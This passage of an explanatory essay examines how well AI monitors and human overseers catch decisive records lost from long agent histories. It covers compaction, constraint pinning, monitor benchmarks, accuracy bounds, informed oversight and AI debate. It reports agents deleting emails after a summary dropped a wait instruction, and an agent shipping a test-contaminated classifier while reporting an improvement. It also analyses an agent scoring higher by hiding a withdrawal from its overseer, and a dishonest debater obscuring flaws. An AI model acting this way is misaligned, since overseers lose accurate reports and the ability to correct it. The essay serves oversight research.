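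On average, the systems promoted 18% of the unendorsed claims in this way, kept 8% with their limits intact and omitted the rest. The 18% figure makes the systems look better than they are, because they omitted most of the claims they could have got wrong. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the claim, the share promoted rose to 56%. Telling the models to preserve the source as well reduced the share to 10%.

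When an agent acted on notes that gave no source, it took the forbidden action in 50.3% of the cases without endorsement and the permitted one in 49.4% of the cases with it, so it could not tell from the notes whether there was an endorsement. For the contracts agent, summarizing could turn the law firm's message "we are cleared to receive your drafts" into a note that reads just like E.

Labels largely solve this. Zhan and colleagues had a model label each note with what its source could authorize. In a test of the complete system, unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%. But labels can only restrict how an agent uses its notes, so they cannot recover a claim the system never wrote down.

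### Keeping rules outside the summary

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning. The harness copies each rule into a protected list that compaction can't change, and puts the exact words back into the context window after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history. Pinning still worked when the list also contained 15 irrelevant rules.

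At that length, a thousand rules would take 47,000 tokens, under 5% of a million-token context window. None of these studies tested whether a model can follow a thousand rules at once, but fitting them in the window is unlikely to be the problem.

Someone first has to find the rules, and Wang and colleagues showed that a small model can find most of them. Their extractor reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a list. It missed 5% to 10% of the constraints in their three artificial settings, but the model that used the list still made the right choice at least 93% of the time, up from 17%.

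Restoring a rule to an agent's context doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it. In another of their experiments, they asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Chen's perfect score with seven newer models suggests that the failure is partly due to the model used here, but Chen's tasks were also different.

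A pinned list also has to stay up to date. If it contains R and E but not V, the harness will restore the mistaken permission to the agent's context after every compaction. An extractor could easily miss V, because "The arrangement from the 19th has ended" reads more like news than a rule. Letting the agent update the list from whatever it reads would be risky, since Chen found that models broke a pinned rule 17% of the time when given a message disguised as a policy change from the operator. A company could avoid both problems by letting only authorized people change the list, as with a register of permissions.

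### Records that nobody would pin

Pinning works because most rules are recognizable as rules, but the record of the law firm's lapsed email domain, which a tool returned on day 12, doesn't look like one. Wang and colleagues' extractor would miss it because it reads only what the user writes. Chen likewise restricts pinning to rules the harness can quote, and leaves out constraints nobody has stated. On day 12, neither the agent nor anyone at the company had reason to think that a domain registration would determine whether an email was safe on day 34.

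A cautious designer could pin every fact that might matter. If the pessimist's first premise is true, that would mean pinning the whole store, which is possible only while the store fits in the context window.

Some harnesses shorten the history without rewriting it. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, tested a method that replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and keeps the user's instructions and the agent's reasoning word for word. This saves a lot of space because tool results made up about 84% of the text in a typical step. On a benchmark of software repairs, the strongest model they tested solved 54.8% of the problems with this method and 53.8% with summaries, at about the same cost. The history still grows, but more slowly, so a very long job would eventually need another way to shorten it.

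This method would preserve R, E and V if people had given them as instructions, but it would remove the result about the domain. The harness could keep the original result in the store, but the agent would then have to think of searching for it. That would be hard because nothing in the email request suggests that the domain has changed hands, which is also why nobody pinned the record.

The pessimist's third premise, that no shortcut reliably picks out the decisive records, therefore looks too strong when those records are explicit rules. A short list that the harness never summarizes protects such rules well, as long as someone maintains it. The premise remains plausible for facts that become important only later, which none of these remedies was designed to protect.

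### Overseers that read the summary

An overseer that reads only the agent's summary cannot see the records the summary left out. If V is missing, the agent will propose the email and cite E. The overseer will find E in the summary, see nothing that cancels it, and approve. Their agreement is no evidence that the email is acceptable, because both relied on the same faulty summary. Adding a second overseer with the same summary would not help.

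A log of the agent's actions doesn't reveal the loss either, because it shows the email but not the rule that disappeared. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness also keep a record each time information moves. The record for each compaction would list the constraints before and after it, with a pointer to the full transcript. An overseer could then compare the two lists without judging which constraints are relevant to the current action.

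They tested this on 240 simulated runs and inserted faults, including dropped constraints, into half of them. A log of tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults, while the fuller records revealed 98.3% with no false alarms. They designed the records with these kinds of fault in mind, so the rate would probably be lower for unanticipated faults. The comparison also covers only what was on the first list. It would show that a summary had dropped V if the harness had listed V as a constraint, but it would show nothing wrong if the summary had dropped the lapsed domain.

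## How often overseers miss what matters

An overseer that reads an agent's full history doesn't depend on the agent's summaries, but it still has to recognize what matters. AI monitors often miss what matters even when they have the evidence, though they can do much better when someone tells them what to check. Human overseers get tired, and they come to trust an agent that usually works. The pessimist's fourth premise is that an overseer that misses a decisive record has failed. That standard is reasonable for serious, irreversible actions, but a poor one for most of an agent's work.

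### Monitors of coding agents

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench, a set of tests for models that monitor coding agents. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- **SpecGAP:** The researchers deleted about five requirements from the document describing a program, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions. The monitor has to identify what the code does that the document no longer mentions.
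- **SilentSwap:** They left the document alone but changed five behaviors in the code, for example by replacing exact matching with a looser comparison. The program still passed all its existing tests. The monitor has to find the five changes.
- **FeedbackTrace:** They took real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had decided, and cut each session off just before the objection. The monitor has to identify the decision and cite one or two pieces of evidence. In one example, an agent's cleanup step risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

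They tested eight models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Each model worked both from the raw material and from an "evidence graph", which sorts the same material by activity. The table gives the range of scores from the weakest model to the strongest, where 1 is perfect.

| Part | What the metric measures | Raw material | Evidence graph |
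|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing requirements (F1) | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SpecGAP | Asking a question that would settle each requirement it identified | 0.31–0.93 | 0.55–0.96 |
| SpecGAP | Citing the right code (F1) | 0.17–0.50 | 0.36–0.60 |
| SilentSwap | Locating all five changes, with half credit for three or four | 0.17–0.51 | 0.23–0.61 |
| SilentSwap | Describing all five changes, with half credit for four | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
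| SilentSwap | Overlap between the lines it cites and the lines that changed | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision, with half credit for a partial match | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing evidence that proves the point, with half credit if it is valid but falls short of proof | 0.35–0.59 | 0.37–0.60 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one of the pieces of evidence that the annotators chose | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

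F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of a monitor's reports that are right and *R* is the share of the omissions it finds. A monitor can't get a high F1 by reporting everything it sees.

On the real sessions, the best monitor scored 0.52 at identifying the decision, which is far better than guessing because a session contains many decisions. But Sun and colleagues had told the monitors that every session contained a decision worth raising, which a real overseer doesn't know. On the other hand, the models ran with their reasoning off or set low, and stronger models have come out since, so the best monitors available now would probably do better.

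The sessions also differ from the law-firm case. The evidence was always something the agent had said or done since the user's latest request, so a monitor never had to cite anything as old as a day-2 rule. Users had also noticed every decision, so the benchmark can't measure how well monitors do on mistakes that nobody notices.

In every failure that Sun and colleagues traced on FeedbackTrace, the monitor's input contained the complete evidence. They traced between 55 and 66 failures for each of three monitors, depending on which model graded the answers. On the other two parts, the input contained the evidence in 69% to 81% of failures. Better retrieval would not have helped in those cases, because the monitor failed to interpret the evidence correctly.

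The same three monitors did worse on longer sessions. In the shortest third, with a median of about 9,500 tokens, they cited the right evidence 67% of the time on average. In the longest third, with a median of about 86,000, that fell to 42%, or 53% with the evidence graph. The long sessions may also have been harder in other ways, since they came from different users and projects.

### Reorganizing the history

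For an agent's session, an ordinary program builds the evidence graph without calling a language model:

1. It cuts the history into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph the agent wrote is one piece, and so is each tool call together with its result.
2. It groups the pieces that belong to one activity under what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported.
3. It groups activities into tasks, and links tasks that follow one another or explicitly cite one another.
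4. It gives the monitor the evidence task by task, with the latest task marked as current.

The program keeps nearly everything rather than filtering for relevance, and changes the order so that a request from early in the session appears next to what the agent did about it. This helped some monitors much more than others. Claude Sonnet 5's score for identifying the decision rose from 0.38 to 0.48, while GPT-5.6 Terra's stayed at 0.51.

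The graph could still fail on the email to the law firm. It omits user messages that led to no reply or action, so it would leave out the withdrawal (V) if V arrived as a notice that the agent never answered. V also refers to the exemption (E) only by date, and a program that looks for identifiers and reply links might not recognize that as a connection.

In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) went further and replaced the history with a short status page. Their program reads each event as it arrives and updates a list of facts about the run, such as the agent's goal, the files it has touched and the tool calls still waiting for a result. They tested it on 12 real sessions by asking two Claude models about things like the user's latest request, the last error and the most-used tool. The models answered from either the status page or the end of the raw log.

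The models scored 0.85 and 0.87 with the status page and about 0.48 with the raw log, which also had them read about 14 times as many tokens. The smaller model with the status page outscored the larger one with the raw log, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge several limits to this comparison. They wrote the questions to match what the page displays, and a simple program could have answered nearly all of them directly from the stored facts. The models could read only the last 100,000 characters of the log, which is under 1% of a typical session. The researchers used a model in place of a human observer, drew on their own sessions, and tested models from only one company. They treat the token savings as the result most likely to carry over, and only if the page covers what the observer wants to know. A page with no entry for permissions would take few tokens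 to read but would not help the observer judge the email.

Their tests of the agent itself show how much this matters. The agent had to follow a chain of 120 files and add up a number from each. It succeeded in 8 of 30 runs with its full history, and in all 30 with a status page that kept a running total. They then had the agent alternately add and subtract the numbers, which made the page's total useless. On a chain of 60 files, it succeeded in 3 of 10 runs with the page and 6 of 10 with the full history. An agent that kept its own notes succeeded in all 5 of its runs.

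In an earlier version, the agent sometimes added a number that the page's total already included. Pakhomov and Nijkamp largely fixed this by having the page list the files its total covered. A list of permissions could likewise include the date it covers. If it were labeled "Exemptions in force as of day 29", an overseer on day 34 would know to look for anything newer, such as V, which is from day 30.

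### The best score a monitor could get

Some misses are unavoidable because nothing the overseer can see would reveal the problem. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a standard result from statistics to work out the best score any monitor could get. The score is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of unacceptable actions blocked + share of acceptable actions approved)

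A monitor that blocks everything scores 50%, and so does one that approves everything.

The limit depends on how different acceptable and unacceptable cases look to the monitor. Take any set of things the monitor might see, and compare how often acceptable and unacceptable cases fall into that set. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference that any choice of set can produce. It runs from 0, when the two kinds of case look exactly alike, to 1, when they never do. The bound is:

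balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2

To prove this, let *A* be the set of inputs the monitor would approve. The monitor approves a share *P*₀(*A*) of the acceptable cases and a share *P*₁(*A*) of the unacceptable ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore ½ + ½(*P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*)), and by definition that difference is at most TV.

Suppose an overseer judges many emails like the one to the law firm. It always sees the ban (R) and the exemption (E). When someone has withdrawn the exemption, the withdrawal reaches the overseer's context window 40% of the time, and nothing else distinguishes the cases. TV is then 0.4, so no overseer can score above 70%. An overseer can reach that limit by blocking only the emails where it sees a withdrawal, because it then blocks 40% of the unacceptable emails and approves all the acceptable ones. A more intelligent model couldn't exceed the limit, but a harness that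 always loaded the withdrawal would raise it to 100%.

Xu then splits a monitor's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts. The formulas use TV*ₕ*, which is like TV but counts only the differences that a monitor with particular background knowledge could use.

| Cause | Share of the shortfall | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | ½ − TV/2 | V is not in the context window |
| Missing knowledge | ½(TV − TV*ₕ*) | The email address is in view, but the overseer doesn't know that a stranger has bought the domain |
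| Unused signal | ½ + TV*ₕ*/2 − balanced accuracy | R, E and V are all in view, but the overseer approves the email |

If TV is 0.8, TV*ₕ* is 0.6 and the monitor scores 65%, then missing information accounts for 10 points of the 35-point shortfall, missing knowledge for 10 and unused signal for 15. Each has a different remedy. Better retrieval can supply missing information, but it doesn't help a monitor use the signal it already has.

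### Telling a monitor what to check

Xu tested how much of the available signal monitors use. In each case, a customer asked an assistant for a stored detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor had to judge whether the answer came from that customer's record or someone else's. Some wrong answers were plausible addresses, which the monitor could not detect from the exchange. Others were obviously wrong, such as a blood type in place of an address. Xu could set TV to any value by changing the mix of the two.

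When TV was 0, all nine models scored about 50%, the best possible score. When TV was 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. The models could recognize an address, so the entire shortfall came from signal they failed to use.

Xu then added an instruction to check whether the answer was the right kind of thing for the question. The average for the seven models that took both tests rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. When TV was 0, the instruction made no difference, as the bound implies.

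The same thing happened when the monitors could see the customer's true record. Six models averaged 68.2% with the record alone and 100% when Xu also told them to compare the record with the answer.

All nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were old, and the tasks were artificial. A current model would probably notice a blood type in place of an address without help. But the problem persists in newer monitors, which also failed on the much subtler decisions in AgentMonBench even when they could see the evidence.

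Longer sessions hurt some monitors but not others. In one version of the test, Xu let the monitors compare the session with a second run in which only other customers' data had changed, and told them what to compare. As the sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, two of the seven models lost up to 39 points, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9. The average declined smoothly, but none of the models followed it closely. A company would have to test its own monitor on long sessions, because good scores on short ones don't predict how it will do on long ones.

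The models also seldom admitted that they couldn't tell, choosing "cannot verify" only 12.6% of the time when Xu offered it on cases that were impossible to decide. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the wrong answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the right ones. An overseer that is supposed to refuse when unsure has to recognize when it is unsure, which these models mostly failed to do.

For the email, "check whether anyone has changed or withdrawn the exemption" would be a useful instruction. Sun and colleagues added a similar checklist to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran five research tasks with and without it. In one task, the agent had to choose the best version of a classifier, and the highest-scoring version had been trained on data derived from the test set. Without the checklist, the agent delivered that version and reported an improvement. With the checklist, it traced where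 the data came from, told the user and kept the original version.

The checklist exposed the problem in all five tasks, but each task was based on a known failure, and the researchers ran each version only once. Like the scripts that Dennett criticized, a checklist helps only with the kinds of problem its author foresaw.

### People as overseers

Few studies have measured how often people miss decisive records in long agent runs. The closest is Yan's simulation, which covered only one simulated day. In it, people who approved or denied every action blocked 60% of the actions they had not asked for. Most of the other evidence comes from fieldwork and research on older kinds of automation.

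In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. One agent had to measure how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

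A company could make the same mistake about its overseer. If the overseer misses V but the law firm deletes the draft unread, no harm follows and the approval looks good. A company that counted only the approvals that ended badly would overestimate the overseer's reliability.

Checking the process takes much longer than checking the result. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to answer a trivia question about which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

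Watching an agent while it works is even harder, because the person has to decide what matters before the agent moves on. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. They think companies tend to provide a pause button but neglect these other conditions.

They recommend showing a few telling signs instead of everything the agent does. One of the biologists plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot does for a person what Xu's extra instruction did for the models, and it has the same weakness, since it still looks fine when an agent's labels are off by a single video frame.

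Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight also wears down the people who do it. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine needs help. Passi and Singh likewise think a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting mistakes.

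According to Mitchell and colleagues, some experienced programmers assume that a coding agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. In SilentSwap, the tests would have caught none of the 500 changes. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and make them stop and think at important points. Their position paper doesn't measure how much those steps would reduce misses.

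Experts disagree about how well humans can oversee AI agents today. Passi argues in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* that effective human oversight of agents is currently infeasible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which draws on 25 interviews, concludes that existing methods largely work for today's systems but are likely to erode. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen, such as models recognizing when someone is testing them.

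The two views are more compatible than they sound. Passi is concerned with people trying to follow what an agent does, while UK AISI is assessing everything developers can use, including models' written reasoning and internal activity. Those methods may reveal that an agent is behaving badly, but not necessarily V. An agent that has lost track of the withdrawal can send the draft in good faith, with nothing suspicious in its reasoning.

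### How many misses are tolerable

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and the right verdict on 20 of them (2%) depends on a remote record. An overseer that finds 80% of those records misses four. Some of those misses may only cause a needless refusal, for example when the missing record is an exemption.

Taken literally, the fourth premise counts this overseer as a failure, along with much better ones. An overseer that finds each record 99% of the time still has an 18% chance of missing at least one of the 20. No human supervisor could avoid every miss either, yet companies don't conclude that supervising employees is impossible.

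An overseer can miss less by raising the alarm more often, but someone has to deal with the false alarms. Sun and colleagues measured the miss and false-alarm rates of three monitors on 50 real sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not. The table shows what would happen if the rates they found with the evidence graph held for the 1,000 actions.

| Monitor | Found, out of 20 | Missed | False alarms, out of 980 |
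|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 1 | 823 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 8 | 294 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 9 | 157 |

Luna misses the least because it flags nearly everything. Reviewing its false alarms at two minutes each would take a person more than 27 hours, compared with about five for GLM-5.3's. GLM-5.3 has higher balanced accuracy, at 69% to Luna's 55%. With the raw sessions, all three monitors scored between 51% and 55%, barely above chance. These rates come from small samples and from models with little or no reasoning, so they are a rough guide at best.

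A company also has to estimate its own miss rate, which it can do by thoroughly auditing a random sample of actions and counting the misses. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in 300 audits is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Finding none therefore rules out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but that still allows about ten misses per 1,000 actions.

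The overseer in the example misses four records in 1,000 actions, a rate of 0.4%. An audit of 300 actions would have about a 30% chance of finding no misses, because only about six of those actions would depend on a remote record. Getting all six right is consistent with missing as many as 39% of such records.

Planting test cases would be more efficient. The company could write 300 requests that each depend on a remote record and count how many of those records the overseer finds. A perfect score would put an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate for similar cases. The company would still need random audits to find the kinds of cases nobody thought to plant.

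Both methods assume that the auditor knows the right answer. If auditors notice only half of the overseer's misses, 300 clean audits are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2%, not 1%. Using another model as the auditor may not help much. Two leading models approved all 40 items in an early version of Xu's test, but a simple count then showed that the wrong answer was the larger or later value in 25 of 28 pairs. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that agreement between judge models doesn't show that the judges are right.

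### Reversible and irreversible actions

A miss rate of 0.4% can be excellent or unacceptable, depending on the task. Suppose correcting a mistaken calendar entry costs $50, while sending a contract draft to the wrong people costs $500,000. The expected loss from misses is 20 cents for each calendar entry and $2,000 for each draft. If a check by a person costs $25 and always catches the mistake, it is worth making when the possible loss exceeds $6,250. If the person catches only 60% of mistakes, the threshold rises to about $10,400.

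If people can undo an action, an overseer can miss the decisive record at first, as long as somebody notices it soon enough. An end-of-day review would be enough for the calendar. But finding V in a review on day 35 can't bring back an email sent on day 34, so the overseer has to find V before the agent sends the email. The fourth premise is therefore close to right for the email but much too strict for the calendar.

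Averages are also a poor guide when one mistake could ruin the company, which might then want to limit the chance of even one miss over the whole job. If the agent will send 50 such emails and the company accepts a 1% chance that any of them is a mistake, each email can carry a risk of only about 0.02%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 15,000 random audits without a miss, which few companies could afford. For these actions, it makes more sense to refuse unless a current entry in a register allows them, and to accept more needless refusals.

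Someone still has to decide which actions are serious. Sun and colleagues labeled each decision in FeedbackTrace as either one the agent must disclose or one merely worth disclosing. The first label covers decisions that break an explicit rule or risk a lot of wasted work, and the second covers choices that are easier to revise. A model drafted the labels, and human reviewers changed a quarter of them.

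Whether an action is reversible can also depend on something recorded much earlier. Deleting a folder is easy to undo if there is a backup, but a tool result from three weeks ago might show that the backups have stopped working. An overseer that missed this result would apply the looser standard for reversible actions to a deletion that needed the stricter one.

The company can avoid some of these judgments by making more actions reversible. It could hold every external email for an hour, which would give the overseer time to search again. It could also send the law firm a link it can disable instead of an attachment, though this protects the draft only until someone opens the link.

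## Whether the overseer must search alone

The overseer can get help searching the store, contrary to the pessimist's fifth premise. The agent can cite the records it relied on, helpers can each read part of the store, and a second model can argue against the action. The second model can help the most, because the overseer then has to check only the records that the two sides cite. But none of this help is useful if everyone misses the decisive record.

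### Why absence is harder to show

It is much easier to show that a decisive record exists than to show that none does. Anyone who knows about the withdrawal (V) can point to it, and the overseer can read it in seconds. But no single record can show that nothing withdraws the exemption (E), so the overseer has to read everything before approving the email, or have a reason to trust someone who has.

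Spot checks are a poor substitute, because a small random sample will probably miss a single decisive record.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies when spot checks are enough. In its setting, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a computation produced a certain result. The computation draws on many answers from an outside source, such as human judgment or a database, and the verifier wants to check only a few of them. This works if the result would stay the same even with a small share of the answers wrong. If the result would hold with 1% of them wrong, for example, the number of checks needed depends mainly on that 1% and hardly at all on the total number of answers.

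Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved earlier that no method works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. Approving the email is like this, because a single record among the 5,000 can reverse the verdict.

Chen and colleagues also found an exception in which the verifier needs only one query. It applies to sources with a special algebraic structure, which a standard encoding can give to a database. This might suit a register of permissions, where everyone agrees on what counts as a current entry. It helps less when the question is whether "The arrangement from the 19th has ended" refers to E.

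### When the agent cites its records

If the agent has to cite its grounds for sending the email, it will cite E. The overseer can then check that E exists and covers the law firm, which would expose an invented or misread permission. But citations don't reveal relevant context that the agent failed to use. An agent that lost V in a compaction will cite E in good faith, and its citations will accurately list everything it used without mentioning V.

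The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a related difficulty, the informed oversight problem. An overseer that rewards an agent for good actions may know less about an action than the agent does. Arbital's *Informed oversight* notes that this can happen even when the overseer is smarter. Suppose action *y* has true value *U*(*y*) and the overseer rewards it with *B*(*y*). Training teaches the agent to maximize *B*(*y*), which is as good as maximizing *U*(*y*) only if the agent can't predict the overseer's errors. An agent that knows about V can predict that an overseer that doesn't know about V will rate the email too highly.

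One proposed solution is to show the overseer the agent's thought processes, but *Informed oversight* notes that the overseer must then understand something about how the agent's mind works. Another is to reward the agent for an informative explanation as well as for the action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objects that this fails when a good explanation would lower the overseer's rating of the action. With invented scores, the email might look like this:

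| What the agent does | Score for the action | Score for the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the email and cites only E | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Sends the email and cites R, E and V | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Refuses and cites R, E and V | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The agent does best by sending the email and not mentioning V. If the overseer valued a justified refusal as highly as a finished job, refusing would score 13 and the agent would have a reason to mention V. So this problem comes partly from rewarding agents too much for finishing.

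Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, want models to "honestly tell us everything they know". They are concerned with harm from misalignment rather than incompetence, so they have in mind a model that knows people would dislike the consequences of its plan. Full disclosure would expose such a plan but not the loss of V, about which the agent has nothing to disclose.

If the harness logs which records were in the agent's context window, the overseer can at least tell the two cases apart. If V was there and the agent didn't cite it, the overseer can ask why. Otherwise, questioning the agent won't help, and someone else has to look for it.

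### Splitting up the reading

Several helpers could share the search. This applies factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a person breaking a difficult task into subtasks, each solvable in a manageable time. If the store held 5,000 records, 50 helpers could read 100 each and report anything that is relevant to the email.

The research organization Ought tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each person sees only a small part of it. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results. The arguments supported claims about movie reviews, and each participant saw one step without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid, so the method was brittle even for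 arguments of one to five steps. Wei Dai commented on the announcement that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later ones.

Errors can also accumulate when a task has many parts. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3, a model from 2020, solve nested arithmetic problems either directly or one step at a time.

| Levels of nesting | Accuracy step by step | Accuracy answering directly |
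|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Working in steps helped at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly because every step had to be right. Current models make far fewer mistakes per step, but 100 steps that are each 99% reliable are all correct only 37% of the time. A search tolerates more mistakes than arithmetic because only the helpers holding R, E and V have to report correctly. If another helper wrongly reports a lunch order, it wastes a little time.

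V is the difficult one to find, because a helper that reads it among 99 unrelated records has no reason to report it. A second round, like the one in R3CON, doubles the reading but finds V. In that round, the overseer tells every helper about E and asks whether anything ended an arrangement made on day 19.

A second round doesn't help if the first one gives no hint of what to ask. The note that Annex B lists the Munich staff's home addresses looks harmless until someone combines it with the draft's destination. To guarantee that some helper sees any given pair of records together, the overseer would have to assign all 1,225 pairs of batches. To guarantee the same for any three records, it would have to assign all 19,600 sets of three batches, and the helpers would read 5.9 million records between them. If the whole store fits in one model's context window, having that model read all 5,000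 records makes much more sense.

### A second model that argues against the action

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the search for objections to an opponent. In this zero-sum game, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements before a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

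The debaters can work from material too large for the judge to read, as long as they can reveal small parts of it and cannot falsify those parts. A harness can ensure this by fetching each cited record directly from the store. A debate about the email might go as follows:

1. The agent claims that the email is permitted. It cites E, which exempts the law firm from the ban in R.
2. The opponent claims that the email is forbidden. It cites V, which withdrew the exemption.
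3. The agent looks for a later record that restores the exemption. It finds none and concedes.

The judge has read three records out of thousands. It doesn't have to search the rest for a record from day 33 that restored the exemption, because the agent had every reason to cite one if it existed. The agent's failure to cite one is much better evidence that no such record exists than the judge's failure to find one in a quick search, though it isn't proof.

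Irving and colleagues think debate has an advantage when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to choose well. In their example, two debaters discuss where someone should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska, the other proposes Bali, and the first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination or think of passports. Likewise, an overseer doesn't have to think to ask about withdrawn exemptions if its opponent model does.

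### What debate could achieve in theory

Irving and colleagues compared debate with a series of complexity classes. Let *H* be a judge that runs in polynomial time, *q* the question, and *x* and *y* the debaters' statements. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Who speaks | The answer is yes if | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *H*(*q*) | P |
| One agent | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
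| An agent, then its opponent | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| Both, for polynomially many turns | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP^PP, and therefore the problem of deciding whether a small δ-relevant set of records exists. In theory, a debate could settle that problem for a judge that couldn't solve it alone. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

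Debate can also handle verdicts that depend on a large number of records. Suppose the agent may not spend more than $100,000 and has paid 1,024 invoices. It states the total for each half of the invoices. If the overall total is false, at least one of those is false too, and the opponent says which. The agent then splits that half in two, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. (Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.)

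*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can settle a debate about a calculation with *s* elementary steps by reading log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other names a step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes log₂ *s* bits, then the step's result and its two inputs, which take one bit each.

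These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater always finds the winning reply if there is one. Chen and colleagues add that debate requires debaters of equal ability, the right incentives, and one side that tells the truth. They doubt that these assumptions are realistic.

### When neither side finds the problem

A real opponent can miss V. Suppose the agent and its opponent each miss a withdrawal 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If every miss comes from a search system or faulty summary they share, both miss it 20% of the time, and the opponent adds nothing. A company would do better with an opponent that searches differently, perhaps by reading the whole store. Debate still requires a search, but a model can do it, which saves the judge's time.

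Sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they found it in debates with human debaters and judges. Their simplest example uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater can show with a standard test that the number isn't prime. The dishonest one picks a number *X* and claims that there are no prime factors below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors, which nobody can find in a practical amount of time.

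The dishonest debater can keep dividing its claims into smaller ones. It can also reply that the honest debater's long proof must contain a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, it will probably find them all correct.

Barnes and Christiano's debaters did much the same with physics questions. A dishonest debater would make a series of plausible supporting claims, each with about a 50% chance of being true. The chance that ten such independent claims are all true is less than one in a thousand, but even the debater who made them may not know which are false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

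The case against the email is small because it needs only R and V. A claim that 10,000 code changes are safe to release together is neither small nor robust. The opponent might know from crash reports that one change is faulty but not know which one.

### Debates between limited debaters

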